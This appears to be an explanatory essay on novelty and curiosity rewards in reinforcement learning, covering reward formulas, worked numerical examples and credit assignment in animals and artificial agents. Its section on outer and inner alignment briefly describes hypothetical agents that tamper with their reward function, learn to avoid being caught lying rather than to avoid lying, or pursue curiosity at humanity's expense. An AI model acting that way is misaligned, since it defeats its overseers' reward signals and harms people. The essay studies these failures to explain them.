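# What an agent rewarded for novelty comes to value: understanding, discovery or unpredictability

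## Novelty rewards and how an agent comes to value things

A novelty reward is a number that a learning program receives for encountering something new, surprising or instructive. Designers use such rewards to make programs explore. It is hard to tell what a program ends up wanting as a result, because the same history of rewards is consistent with several different wants.

Suppose an agent (a program that chooses actions and learns from the results) is trained in a large building full of closed doors. It gets one point each time it opens a door to a room it has not seen. In this building, three things happen together whenever it earns a point. The agent sees something new. It understands the building better, because each room fills in part of the floor plan. It also encounters something it didn't predict, because it couldn't know whether the door led to a kitchen or a stairwell.

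Then somebody moves the agent to a second building, where wanting discovery, wanting unpredictability and wanting understanding would lead it to do different things. The top floor has a thousand unopened rooms that the agent knows are exact copies of one it has already seen, so opening them would bring new places but no surprise and nothing to learn. In the lobby, which it has crossed many times, a screen shows random static. The agent can never predict the next picture, and watching teaches it nothing. It also has enough old observations of the lifts to work out, by thinking alone, what determines which floors they go to. Its training record doesn't show which of these it will do, because an agent with any one of the three wants would have opened the same doors and collected the same points.

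### Reward, value and planning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a running score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the agent acts, observes the result, and adjusts how it chooses actions to increase the total reward it can expect. The reward function is the fixed rule that issues the score. For the agent in the building, it is one line of code that awards a point whenever the room in view is not on a list of rooms already seen. The agent receives only the points and never sees the code.

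Points arrive after the fact, though, and an agent has to choose beforehand. So it learns a value function, which estimates for any situation how much reward is still to come from there. A standard way to learn it is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the situation the agent was just in, s′ is the one it has moved to, and r is the reward it got on the way. V(s) is its current estimate of the value of s. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward (at 0 the agent ignores the future). α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, which is what the agent got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before.

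Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. The agent stands at an unopened door, opens it and gets its point. Its estimate for "standing at an unopened door" rises from 0 to 0.5. Later it walks down a corridor to another unopened door. Before it gets any new reward, its estimate for the corridor rises from 0 to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. Value has spread one step back from the reward, so the agent starts to favour corridors.

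That arithmetic assumes that the agent represents both doors under one description. Each door can be opened for the first time only once, so value learned at the first door carries over to the second only if the agent treats them as instances of the same thing. The shared description could be "standing at an unopened door", "about to learn more of the floor plan" or "about to see something unpredictable", and the formula gives the same numbers for each. Which description gains the value is determined by credit assignment, a part of the learning process that the formula doesn't specify.

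The choice matters more for an agent that plans. Some agents learn a world-model, a model of how things are and what follows from what. Murphy describes how such an agent can search through the consequences of possible actions before taking any of them, usually alternating between improving the model and using it. The value function scores the imagined outcomes, and the agent carries out the plan that scores best. In this sense, an agent wants whatever its value function scores highly in a plan. A planning agent can imagine the lobby screen, or a thousand identical rooms, and its value function has to score them long before the agent has received any reward for either.

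### Why designers pay for novelty

In many tasks the outside reward is rare. For example, a maze might give a reward only at the exit, with twenty two-way junctions on the route, where any wrong turn sends the agent back to the start. At first the agent's value estimates are all zero, so it has no reason to prefer any turn and picks at random. It gets through about once in a million attempts. Until it first reaches the exit, the temporal-difference error is zero at every step and the agent learns nothing about what to do.

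More randomness doesn't help much. Murphy describes a common recipe in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. The agent often dithers, switching between actions from step to step without getting anywhere. Adding a novelty reward gives it something to learn from along the way. In the usual arrangement, described in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the agent's total reward at each step is the outside reward plus the novelty reward multiplied by a weight the designer picks. In the maze, each junction the agent has not seen would then give a small reward, and the first useful feedback would come within a few steps.

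Animals seem to have evolved something similar. Singh, Lewis and colleagues collect the evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that exploring became attractive only because it led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such link. And a learned attraction fades unless the animal keeps getting the original reward alongside it, whereas the chance to explore stays attractive without that pairing.

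They conclude that novelty, like food and pain, belongs to the reward function rather than the value function. The value function then learns to predict novelty, just as it learns to predict food, so anything that signals novelty, such as a door handle, also becomes attractive. This doesn't fully settle what the agent is after, because a rat crossing the grid would look the same whether it sought a new place, a better map or a surprise.

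### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI that would learn roughly as brains do, divides the brain along the same line. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first, and it has to learn everything it comes to know. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's work, says that this subsystem models the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work (the value function). The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way. It contains evolved rules and issues reward when, for instance, a hungry animal eats.

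Byrnes claims that the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to stand for debt or soy sauce, because the cortex learns its own concepts during life. A rule in the Steering Subsystem therefore cannot refer to those concepts and has to work from cruder signals, while the value function has only the learned concepts to work with. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2022, revised 2026) argues that credit for a reward can go only to concepts in the world-model, and early in training there are hardly any. An agent with no concept of a room cannot want new rooms, but it might have a concept closer to "the picture changed" and want that.

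Byrnes presents this as a hypothesis. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he puts the learning part at more than 90 per cent of the brain. Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about the hypothesis. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as likely opponents, because they hold that evolution built a good deal of specialised content into the cortex.

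It is also a hypothesis about a kind of AI that nobody has built, a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose source code includes a reward function written by programmers. Byrnes treats today's large language models as a different sort of system, arguing that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. That distinction is less clear than it was, and Murphy devotes a whole chapter to reinforcement learning and language models. Still, the part of the hypothesis that matters for novelty rewards requires only a fixed rule that issues reward, a learned store of concepts, and a value function defined over those concepts. One can accept that much for an artificial agent while doubting all the neuroanatomy.

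Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need a curiosity drive, meaning a novelty reward in its reward function, and the reason has to do with getting started. Consider a capable AGI that is trying to invent a better solar cell. It would look for new information and chase up surprises with no novelty reward at all, because it would have learned from experience that these habits lead to better solar cells. Curiosity would be a means to an end. But an agent at the start of training has had no such experience. It knows nothing about the world or itself, and has no solar-cell plan for curiosity to serve. Something has to push it towards informative experience before it can see the use of it, and on Byrnes's account that is the reward function's job. (By the same reasoning the drive might be dispensable later.)

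The argument seems right for an agent that starts from nothing. It is weaker for one that starts from a network trained on human writing, which already has a good deal of knowledge and perhaps the habit of looking things up. Byrnes also doubts that curiosity would be enough by itself, because it has no particular direction. A curious agent might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. He suggests a further built-in pull towards things like human speech.

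### Two ways to go wrong

The designer's intention has to pass through two stages before it becomes something the agent wants, and it can get lost at either.

The reward function may reward the wrong thing. Byrnes calls this a failure of outer alignment, and others call it specification gaming. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Novelty rewards have the same weakness. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved this for a small imaginary machine in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. The machine's alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect or play. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display. Playing keeps the display on, so that pressing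 buttons brings up digits and colours according to a random rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

An agent that inspects misses nothing of substance, because it knows the display's rule and could imitate its output by tossing coins. An agent that plays can never make up for what it skipped, since the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent. Inspection is therefore the better way to explore, yet every policy that maximises a reward for surprising observations skips it. The same is true of a reward for rarely seen observations, once the scoring runs to 64 steps or more. Viteri and colleagues also prove that some rewards for gains in information avoid this failure under stated conditions, so the problem lies with particular rewards rather than with rewarding novelty in general. Their theorems apply to policies that maximise the reward exactly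 and do not cover what an agent would learn in training.

Novelty is seldom the designer's ultimate goal, so even a flawless novelty reward would usually fail to match what the designer wants. Byrnes imagines an AGI so curious about the digits of π that it covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them, at humanity's expense.

The other failure, which Byrnes calls a failure of inner alignment, occurs when the learned value function departs from what the reward function rewards. When an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only during training, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward was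 correctly given for collecting the coin, but "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned the second. The agent in the building is in the same position, except that it could have learned any of three goals instead of two.

Byrnes points out that many value functions agree with any actual history of reward and differ only in situations outside it. An agent that has been caught every time it lied can't tell from its rewards whether the penalty is for lying or for getting caught. One value function, which assigns high value to receiving reward itself, fits every possible history. An agent with that value function would tamper with its own reward function if it could. So a closer match between value and reward is not always an improvement, and Byrnes says that an update that taught the agent to like tampering would be bad even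 though it made the agent's predictions more accurate.

The two failures are harder to tell apart with novelty rewards than with coins. A coin gives the same reward on each visit, but the reward for entering a room depends on what the agent has already seen or can already predict, so it changes as the agent learns. Byrnes concedes that his division into outer and inner failures sometimes breaks down for rewards that depend on the agent's own thinking. The failures can also offset each other. Suppose the agent is rewarded for surprise, so that watching static earns reward, but the training building had no screens. The agent may have come to want understanding, in which case it would walk past the screen in the second building, as its designer wanted, even though watching it would earn reward. If the agent is still learning, though, even a glance at the static earns some reward and shifts its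 value function.

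## What each kind of novelty reward pays for

The agent in the building gets a point for any room that is not on its list, but designers have also rewarded wrong predictions, improving predictions, changes of belief and shorter descriptions of the past. All of these would give points for opening doors in a building where each new room surprises the agent and teaches it something. The rewards start to differ once the agent has learned what there is to learn, or when there was nothing to learn.

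Three screens are enough to show the disagreement. Each shows picture A or picture B, once a second. The still screen always shows A, the pattern screen repeats AAAB, and the coin screen shows whichever picture a fair coin picks. The agent begins by giving A and B equal odds on every screen. After that it predicts from its own tallies, adding one imaginary A and one imaginary B so that it is never quite certain. After a hundred As on the still screen, it gives the next A a probability of 101/102. On the pattern screen it keeps a separate tally for each run of three pictures, because otherwise it could never learn that B follows AAA. (This is generous to the agent. A real one would have to work out for itself which screen needs a memory.)

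### Counting visits

The simplest formula rewards rarity:

count bonus = β / √N

The bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen something, including this time, and β is a weight the designer picks. The square root is there because an agent's uncertainty about a situation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains. With β at 1, the agent gets 1 the first time it sees a picture, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. The bonus never reaches zero, and the total over N visits is about 2√N, which grows without limit.

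This reward doesn't depend on prediction. After 100 pictures on the pattern screen, the agent has seen A 75 times and B 25 times, so B earns more than A, even though the agent predicts both almost perfectly. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review of the neuroscience by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, uses the same AAAB sequence to separate novelty from surprise. Novelty depends on how often the animal or agent has met a thing before, and surprise depends on how unexpected the thing is in its context.

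The count bonus also shrinks on the coin screen, but only because that screen has just two pictures and the agent soon has seen each about 50 times. Suppose the screen showed static instead, on a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. There are 2^10,000 possible frames, so the agent will never see the same one twice. N is 1 every time, and the agent collects the full bonus every second for as long as it watches. Counting therefore doesn't always keep an agent from being drawn to randomness. The two screens are equally patternless, but the bonus depends on what the designer counts as one state. If the designer counted all static as a single state, the bonus would fade there too.

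Bellemare and colleagues note that in large environments the count of earlier visits is almost always zero, which makes it useless as a measure of novelty. Their remedy is a pseudo-count. The agent learns a density model, which assigns a probability to any picture it might see. Let ρ be the probability of a picture now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that picture once more. The pseudo-count is then

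N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a picture once more raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, N̂ is 1.94, as if the agent had seen the picture about twice. Seeing something familiar again hardly changes its probability, so N̂ is large and the bonus is small. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 trap-filled rooms in the first level within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

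The density model now determines what counts as a state. Suppose it treats each pixel of the static as an independent coin flip. After 10,000 frames, a new frame has a pseudo-count of about 0.6, so it still gets a large bonus. After a million frames, which take over eleven days to watch, the pseudo-count is about 100 and the bonus is small, even though the agent has never seen that frame before.

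### Prediction error

An agent can instead earn reward for being wrong. Two versions are common:

squared error = (x − p)²

surprise = −log₂ p(x)

In the first formula, x is 1 if the picture is A and 0 if it is B, and p is the probability the agent gave to A. For richer observations, *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of the difference between the predicted and the actual observation. In the second formula, p(x) is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none.

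At the start, the agent earns 0.25 in squared error, or 1 bit of surprise, on every screen. On the still and pattern screens, both figures fall towards zero as the agent learns. On the coin screen they stay at 0.25 and 1 bit forever, even though the agent's prediction is as good as possible. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore keeps earning reward from randomness after the reward from anything predictable has run out. Researchers call a source of endless randomness, such as the coin screen, a noisy TV.

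### Learning progress and information gain

One response is to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself. If e(n) is the agent's error about some event after n observations,

learning progress = e(n) − e(n+1)

On the still screen, the first A reduces the agent's surprise at the next A from 1 bit to 0.58, so the agent receives a reward of 0.42 bits. Each reward is the difference between successive errors, so the rewards for any one prediction can total no more than the initial error, here 1 bit. Learning progress must eventually run out unless the agent finds something else to predict.

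The agent can't improve on its initial predictions of the coin, because its error starts at 1 bit and no predictor can do better. The first flip makes its predictions slightly worse. After seeing a single A, the agent gives A a probability of two thirds, which raises its expected surprise to 1.08 bits and results in a small negative reward.

An agent's error can also fall without the agent learning anything. When it turns from the coin screen to the still screen, its error drops from 1 bit to almost nothing. To measure progress, the designer therefore has to compare errors on the same material.

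Information gain looks at the agent's beliefs about how the world works:

information gain = Σ b′(h) ln [ b′(h) / b(h) ]

Here h runs over the hypotheses the agent is considering, b(h) is the agent's belief in h before the observation, and b′(h) is its belief afterwards. The sum becomes an integral for a coin's bias, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An agent that thinks two hypotheses are equally likely and then rules one out gains 0.69 nats.

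On the coin screen, the hypotheses are the coin's possible biases. The first flip earns 0.19 nats because it changes what the agent believes, even though it makes the agent's predictions worse. Yu and Goyal (*Principle of Information Increase*, 2023) study this coin model in connection with quantum measurement and find that after n flips, the expected gain from one more approaches 1/(2n) nats, which is 0.005 at n = 100.

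The reward per flip shrinks, but the total grows without limit. The agent gains about 1.15 nats between the tenth flip and the hundredth, and about as much again between the hundredth and the thousandth. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby show in *Predictability, complexity and learning* that this logarithmic growth is typical of any source the agent can describe with a fixed number of unknown quantities. According to *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, the total for K unknowns grows as (K/2) ln n after n observations, so the nth observation adds about K/(2n).

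The reward therefore depends on what the agent thinks it might find. Suppose it suspects a hidden pattern in the coin and keeps a separate tally for each of the eight possible runs of three pictures. It now has eight unknowns, and the reward for the hundredth flip is roughly 0.04 nats instead of 0.005. An agent that kept suspecting longer patterns could keep the reward up much longer. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case of a viewer who can't rule out hidden messages in a noisy television and so watches it forever, hoping for information.

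Even without such suspicions, after 100 pictures the coin yields about seven times as much information per picture as the pattern screen and about a hundred times as much as the still screen. This is because a bias near one half takes far more data to estimate precisely than a certainty does. The agent can gain only about 0.42 nats in total from the still screen and about 1.7 from the pattern screen. So information gain rewards learning, but some of that learning is just a more precise estimate of a coin's bias.

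Yu and Goyal distinguish the formula above, which compares beliefs just before and just after a flip, from one that measures how much further the flip has moved the agent from its original beliefs. The two have the same expected value before the flip. Afterwards, the second can be negative if a very unlikely result has left the agent less sure than it was. Yu and Goyal prefer it for that reason, but as a reward it would penalise an agent for a discovery that undermined its beliefs.

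Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of density models, information gain is never more than 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count, whereas the count bonus falls only as 1/√N̂. They also cite a result by Kolter and Ng that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal exploration, because the agent stops trying things too soon. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) also credits the pseudo-count bonus with the stronger guarantees. So a designer has a sound reason to keep rewarding the agent for visits after it has stopped learning much from them.

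### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes to reward an agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has experienced:

compression progress = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits that a model needs to reproduce the history. Both models have to describe the same history, which avoids the trap of comparing errors on different material. A hundred pictures from the pattern screen take 100 bits at one bit per picture. If the agent discovers that "AAAB, 25 times" reproduces them, and can write that in 20 bits, it earns 80 bits at once. After that the pattern screen has almost nothing left to give. A hundred coin flips remain 100 bits long however hard the agent works on them. Schmidhuber accordingly counts both a dark room and a screen of white noise as boring, since neither allows further compression.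 (He also derives beauty, art and humour from the same formula, a much larger claim.)

The agent can earn this reward without seeing anything new, unlike a reward for rarity or prediction error. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the model keeps improving in the background by working through stored observations, and the agent is rewarded whenever the model compresses them further. The agent in the second building could be rewarded for working out how the lifts behave from its old observations, whereas a count bonus would give it nothing for that. One variant of C also adds the logarithm of the model's running time, so that halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. Under that variant, the agent would also be rewarded for finding a quicker route to an explanation it already has.

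With 100 pictures behind it on each screen, and both rules already found by its compressor, the agent can expect roughly these rewards for the next picture:

| Reward | Still screen | Pattern screen | Coin screen | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus (β = 1) | 0.10 | 0.11 for A, 0.20 for B | 0.14 | shrinks slowly, never to zero |
| Squared error | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.25 | lasts only on the coin screen |
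| Surprise | 0.01 bits | 0.05 bits | 1 bit | lasts only on the coin screen |
| Learning progress | 0.0001 bits | 0.002 bits | about 0 | runs out |
| Information gain | 0.00005 nats | 0.0007 nats | 0.005 nats | fades, slowest on the coin screen |
| Compression progress | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | runs out |

### Rewards that depend on what the agent knows

None of these rewards belongs to the picture itself. Two agents can look at the same B at the same moment and earn different amounts, because one of them has been watching for longer. In general, an event earns a reward the first time and less after that. (The coin is an exception under prediction error, since a flip never becomes easier to predict.)

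In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on things visible from outside, such as the agent's actions and the state of the world. His example of a non-behaviorist reward is curiosity, and he says such rewards are rare in textbooks. Five of the six formulas are also non-behaviorist, since nobody could calculate an agent's surprise from a video of it without looking at its model. The exception is a simple count bonus, which is behaviorist by the letter of the definition because anyone with a full recording could tally the visits, though a pseudo-count is not.

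A reward that shrinks as the agent learns also makes future reward harder to estimate. The value function bases its estimates on past rewards, so an agent that received high rewards at the pattern screen yesterday will go back today expecting more of them, and will lower its estimate only after receiving less. Schmidhuber argues that a good learning algorithm would have to predict the decline, and notes that traditional algorithms aren't guaranteed to do well in such cases. To predict it, the agent needs some representation of what it doesn't yet know, as well as of what it currently observes.

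### Comparing the rewards in simulation

*Merits of Curiosity* (2025), by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, reports a systematic test of how much the choice of formula affects what an agent does. They generated artificial worlds of 100 places, joined into corridors and rooms, and released agents that each sought one of six kinds of reward. Three of these, novelty, surprise and information gain, are close relatives of the formulas above. The other three were for having many controllable options, behaving in varied and unpredictable ways, and reaching places that are hard to get to.

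Some worlds had a "sink" room, which was easy to enter from elsewhere, and some had a "source" room with exits to many distant places. In others, one room sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring place instead of the one it chose. There were also plain worlds, and mixed worlds with one room of each type. Gruaz and colleagues ran the agents for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each class, then repeated the comparison on 135 variants. They scored each agent on how many places it had found, how accurate its map was, and how evenly it spread its visits.

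Across the variants, information gain did best on finding places and on the accuracy of the map, and novelty did best on even visiting. Much depended on the world's layout, though, and no reward did best everywhere. Novelty-seekers were among the best at finding places when the world was a single long line. They were among the worst when it branched like a tree, because they sometimes chose a rarely visited place over an untried action and so missed whole branches. Sinks instead held back agents seeking surprise or information gain, which tried every action, including many that dropped them back into the sink. An agent rewarded for an equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures in nearly every world.

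The agents differed most after they had finished learning. Gruaz and colleagues gave them the true map of a mixed world and let them run for another 10,000 steps. The surprise-seekers spent much of their time in the random room. The novelty-seekers kept visiting every part of the world almost equally often. The study defined novelty as −log(frequency), which measures how rarely a place is visited relative to the others, so their reward never ran out. An agent that divides its time equally among 100 places receives 4.6 nats at every step. The agents that sought information gain had nothing left to learn, so they received no reward and moved at random.

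Gruaz and colleagues also calculated the rewards each formula would have given an agent moving at random. While that agent was still learning, the rewards for surprise and for information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. During learning, it is therefore hard to tell from the rewards alone whether an agent is being rewarded for surprise or for information gain, even though the two formulas later lead agents to quite different places.

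The study is a limited guide to trained agents. Its agents had perfect memories and planned with the reward formula itself, so they pursued exactly what it rewarded. An agent that receives only the points would have to guess what they were for. The study's information gain also differs slightly from the one defined above, because it compares the agent's predictions of the next place before and after a step instead of its beliefs about the probabilities behind them.

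### What researchers now call curiosity

Modirshanechi and colleagues found in 2023 that no single definition of curiosity was widely accepted, but they saw growing agreement that curious behaviour involves seeking or reacting to information and does not serve some further goal. Gruaz and colleagues distinguish what a curious agent seeks (one of the rewards) from why seeking it is useful (one of the objectives they scored). Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. They treat information gain as one variation on a more general drive to follow diverse paths through the world, and food and water as means to keep following them.

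*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Schmidhuber, proposes a stricter definition of curiosity for agents built on large language models. It stays close to the older idea of learning progress. To count as curious, a system has to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and improve those predictions from what it observes during the task. It has to choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keep the improvement after the text it was working from is gone. An open-ended curious agent would also choose its own questions.

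By this standard, they argue, most current language-model agents explore at random. While such an agent works, its network is a fixed function from text to probable next words, and producing more varied output does not change what it has learned about the world. They object in particular to a method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which gives a language model a bonus when it assigns a low probability to its own answer. The calculation resembles the one for surprise, but it measures how improbable the model's words are instead of the environment's response, so the model can get the bonus by writing something odd.

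One objection is that a language model does learn during a task, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate in the text it is reading. Amayuelas and colleagues largely agree, but reply that such an agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that it loses the improvement when the text is removed. The first claim seems testable, because an agent might pick informative actions without a separate component that tells it to. They concede this for systems whose workings nobody can inspect, concluding only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them.

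Some systems already come close. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the change, which is essentially information gain. WorldLLM keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. It did best when rewarded for prediction error, and worse when rewarded for learning progress, because progress was hard to estimate.

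The proposed definition doesn't specify which of these the agent values. Amayuelas and colleagues allow prediction error, information gain or learning progress as the measure of expected improvement, although these lead to opposite behaviour on the coin screen. In their test for choosing actions in order to learn, a curious agent should prefer the more informative of two otherwise equal actions, and the preference should vanish when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal. But if that means switching off the reward after training, an agent that had come to value information for its own sake would fail the test, because it would keep choosing the informative action without the reward.

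## How one concept gets the credit for a reward

When the agent in the building opens a door and gets its point, only some of the concepts in its world-model gain value. Byrnes proposes several rules for which ones do. He means them for brains and brain-like AGI, but they mostly follow from ordinary ways of training a value function, so they should apply at least roughly to any agent that plans with learned concepts.

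### Whatever the agent is thinking about

As a basic rule, credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. A thought, in Byrnes's sense, includes everything the agent is currently seeing, remembering or planning. The value function bases its estimate on the active concepts. If the reward is higher than the estimate, the update raises the value of those concepts. Inactive concepts had no part in the estimate, so their value stays the same.

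Nothing in this process checks what caused the reward. Byrnes mentions someone who wins a prize and credits their lucky underwear. In *The technical alignment problem*, someone punched by Tessa mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa and ends up nervous around Jessa.

An agent that credits the wrong concept may keep doing so after it learns the true cause. *Classical Conditioning* (Eelen, 2018) retells a story about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and was sick that night. The cause turned out to be flu, but Seligman went on hating the sauce. A distinction between two learning processes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) can explain this. One process updates the agent's world-model from what it observes, and the other updates its desires from reward. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a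 new belief but no new desire. Likewise, the news about the flu changed what Seligman believed about the sauce without changing how it tasted to him.

In the building, an agent that was thinking about the floor plan when it got its point would therefore credit a different concept than an agent that was looking at the furniture.

### Built-in biases and timing

Some concepts are more likely to get credit than others. Eelen describes the best-known evidence, an experiment that Garcia and Koelling published in 1966. Thirsty rats drank salty water from a tube, and every lick set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats became ill, either from X-rays or lithium chloride in the water. Others got an electric shock two seconds after drinking. Garcia and Koelling then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the light and noise, and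 the shocked rats did the opposite.

Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive signals about taste but not about sights and sounds. It could then give credit only to tastes, with all other candidates ruled out in advance. This restriction can speed up learning because it leaves fewer candidates to sort through. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* notes that rats can learn a taste aversion from a single bout of illness.

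Another experiment in Eelen's essay suggests that the bias toward taste is weaker than that. Rudy, Iwens and Best first taught rats to associate a black cage with nausea. When they then added the taste of saccharin, the rats didn't learn to associate it with nausea. So although taste has an advantage, a rat can also learn to connect nausea with a place, if the place is striking and unfamiliar enough.

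The designer of an artificial agent chooses the value function's inputs. If the only input is the current camera picture, the agent can't come to value understanding, because a picture doesn't show whether the agent's predictions have improved.

Which concept gets the credit also depends on when the update runs. In another of Byrnes's examples, someone is walking down the street thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back. If the update ran immediately, the television programme would get the blame. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the punch before the update runs.

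Taste aversion is again unusual, because an animal can still learn it when hours pass between the meal and the illness (Eelen mentions a record of 24 hours). Byrnes cites evidence that taste neurons stay in a special chemical state, called an eligibility trace, for several hours after they fire, and proposes that the credit goes to whichever neurons are in that state. Eelen prefers the explanation that the sick rat remembers what it ate. He cites experiments by Lett in which rats also learned across long delays in more ordinary tasks when the set-up reminded them of the earlier cue.

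When a novelty reward arrives depends on its formula. A count bonus arrives as soon as the agent sees a new room, perhaps before it has worked out where the room fits in the floor plan. That timing would favour crediting "new sight" over "understanding gained". A reward for compression progress may arrive long after the observation. By then the agent may be walking down a corridor, and the corridor could get the credit unless the agent notices that it has just understood something.

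### Why the first good predictor keeps its place

A concept can be active at the right moment and still get no credit. The psychologist Leon Kamin showed this by repeatedly giving rats a shock after a signal such as a light. Once the rats feared the light, he added a noise, so that both came before each shock. The noise now perfectly predicted the shock, but when Kamin played it alone, the rats hardly reacted. Psychologists call this blocking. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape during a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel keeps using the shape, and it later ignores the smell when the shape is absent, even though the smell is more noticeable.

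Byrnes calls this pattern "finders keepers". Once the value function predicts a reward well, little error remains, and without error there is no more credit to assign. An equally good predictor that comes later therefore doesn't replace the first adequate one, though a better one still can.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that blocking refuted the idea that animals link any two events that occur close together in time. Animals start learning about the added cue again if the experimenter changes the outcome, for instance by giving more food than they expect. Steinberg and colleagues got rats to learn about an added cue by stimulating their dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists think signal errors in predicting reward.

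*Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* (Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami, 2015) reports blocking in crickets and evidence against the explanation that the animals just stop paying attention to a redundant cue.

It is less clear how reliable blocking is. Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that they tested a distorted version of the effect, and questions their choice of stimuli, repeated tests and reliance on a single control procedure. A study of mice, *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, describes the effect as robust but found that a visual cue needed prolonged training before it would block another. Without that training, blocking could fail even when the mice were already responding to the cue as strongly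 as they ever would, the point at which it should block on the simple account. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, a 2023 experiment in which people judged which foods cause an allergic reaction, found a real but very small effect (0.15 standard deviations).

So in animals, being learned first is an advantage of uncertain size. In an artificial agent, the size of this advantage depends on the designer's update rule, and blocking follows from the arithmetic of some common rules.

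### Three concepts and one reward

The usual model of blocking is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which gives each concept a weight w:

w ← w + α(r − Σw)

The agent's estimate is Σw, the sum of the active concepts' weights. The reward is r, and α again sets how far one experience shifts a weight. Every active concept gets the same correction. The rule is the earlier temporal-difference update with γ set to 0 and the estimate divided among concepts.

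Suppose each new room activates "new sight", "understanding gained" and "unpredicted event", and earns a reward of 1. With α = 0.1 and all weights starting at zero, the first room raises each weight to 0.1. The estimate for the second room is then 0.3, which leaves an error of 0.7, so each weight rises to 0.17. The error shrinks by 30 per cent with each room, and each weight approaches 1/3.

The split is equal only because the agent learns about all three concepts equally fast. If "new sight" were more noticeable and the agent learned about it three times as fast as about each of the others, it would end with 3/5 of the credit and the others with 1/5 each. Psychologists call this overshadowing.

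If "new sight" is the only one of the three concepts the agent has at first, its weight climbs to 1. If the other two appear after that, their weights stay at 0 because the estimate is already right. If they appear when "new sight" has reached only 0.8, the three concepts share the remaining 0.2 equally, and their weights end at about 0.87, 0.07 and 0.07.

All of these agents predict a reward of 1 for every new room, so their training records look the same. They differ on television static, which offers a new sight and an unpredicted event but no understanding. They also differ on a proof that the agent works out in its head, which offers only understanding if the agent already expected the result and doesn't count the proof as a new sight.

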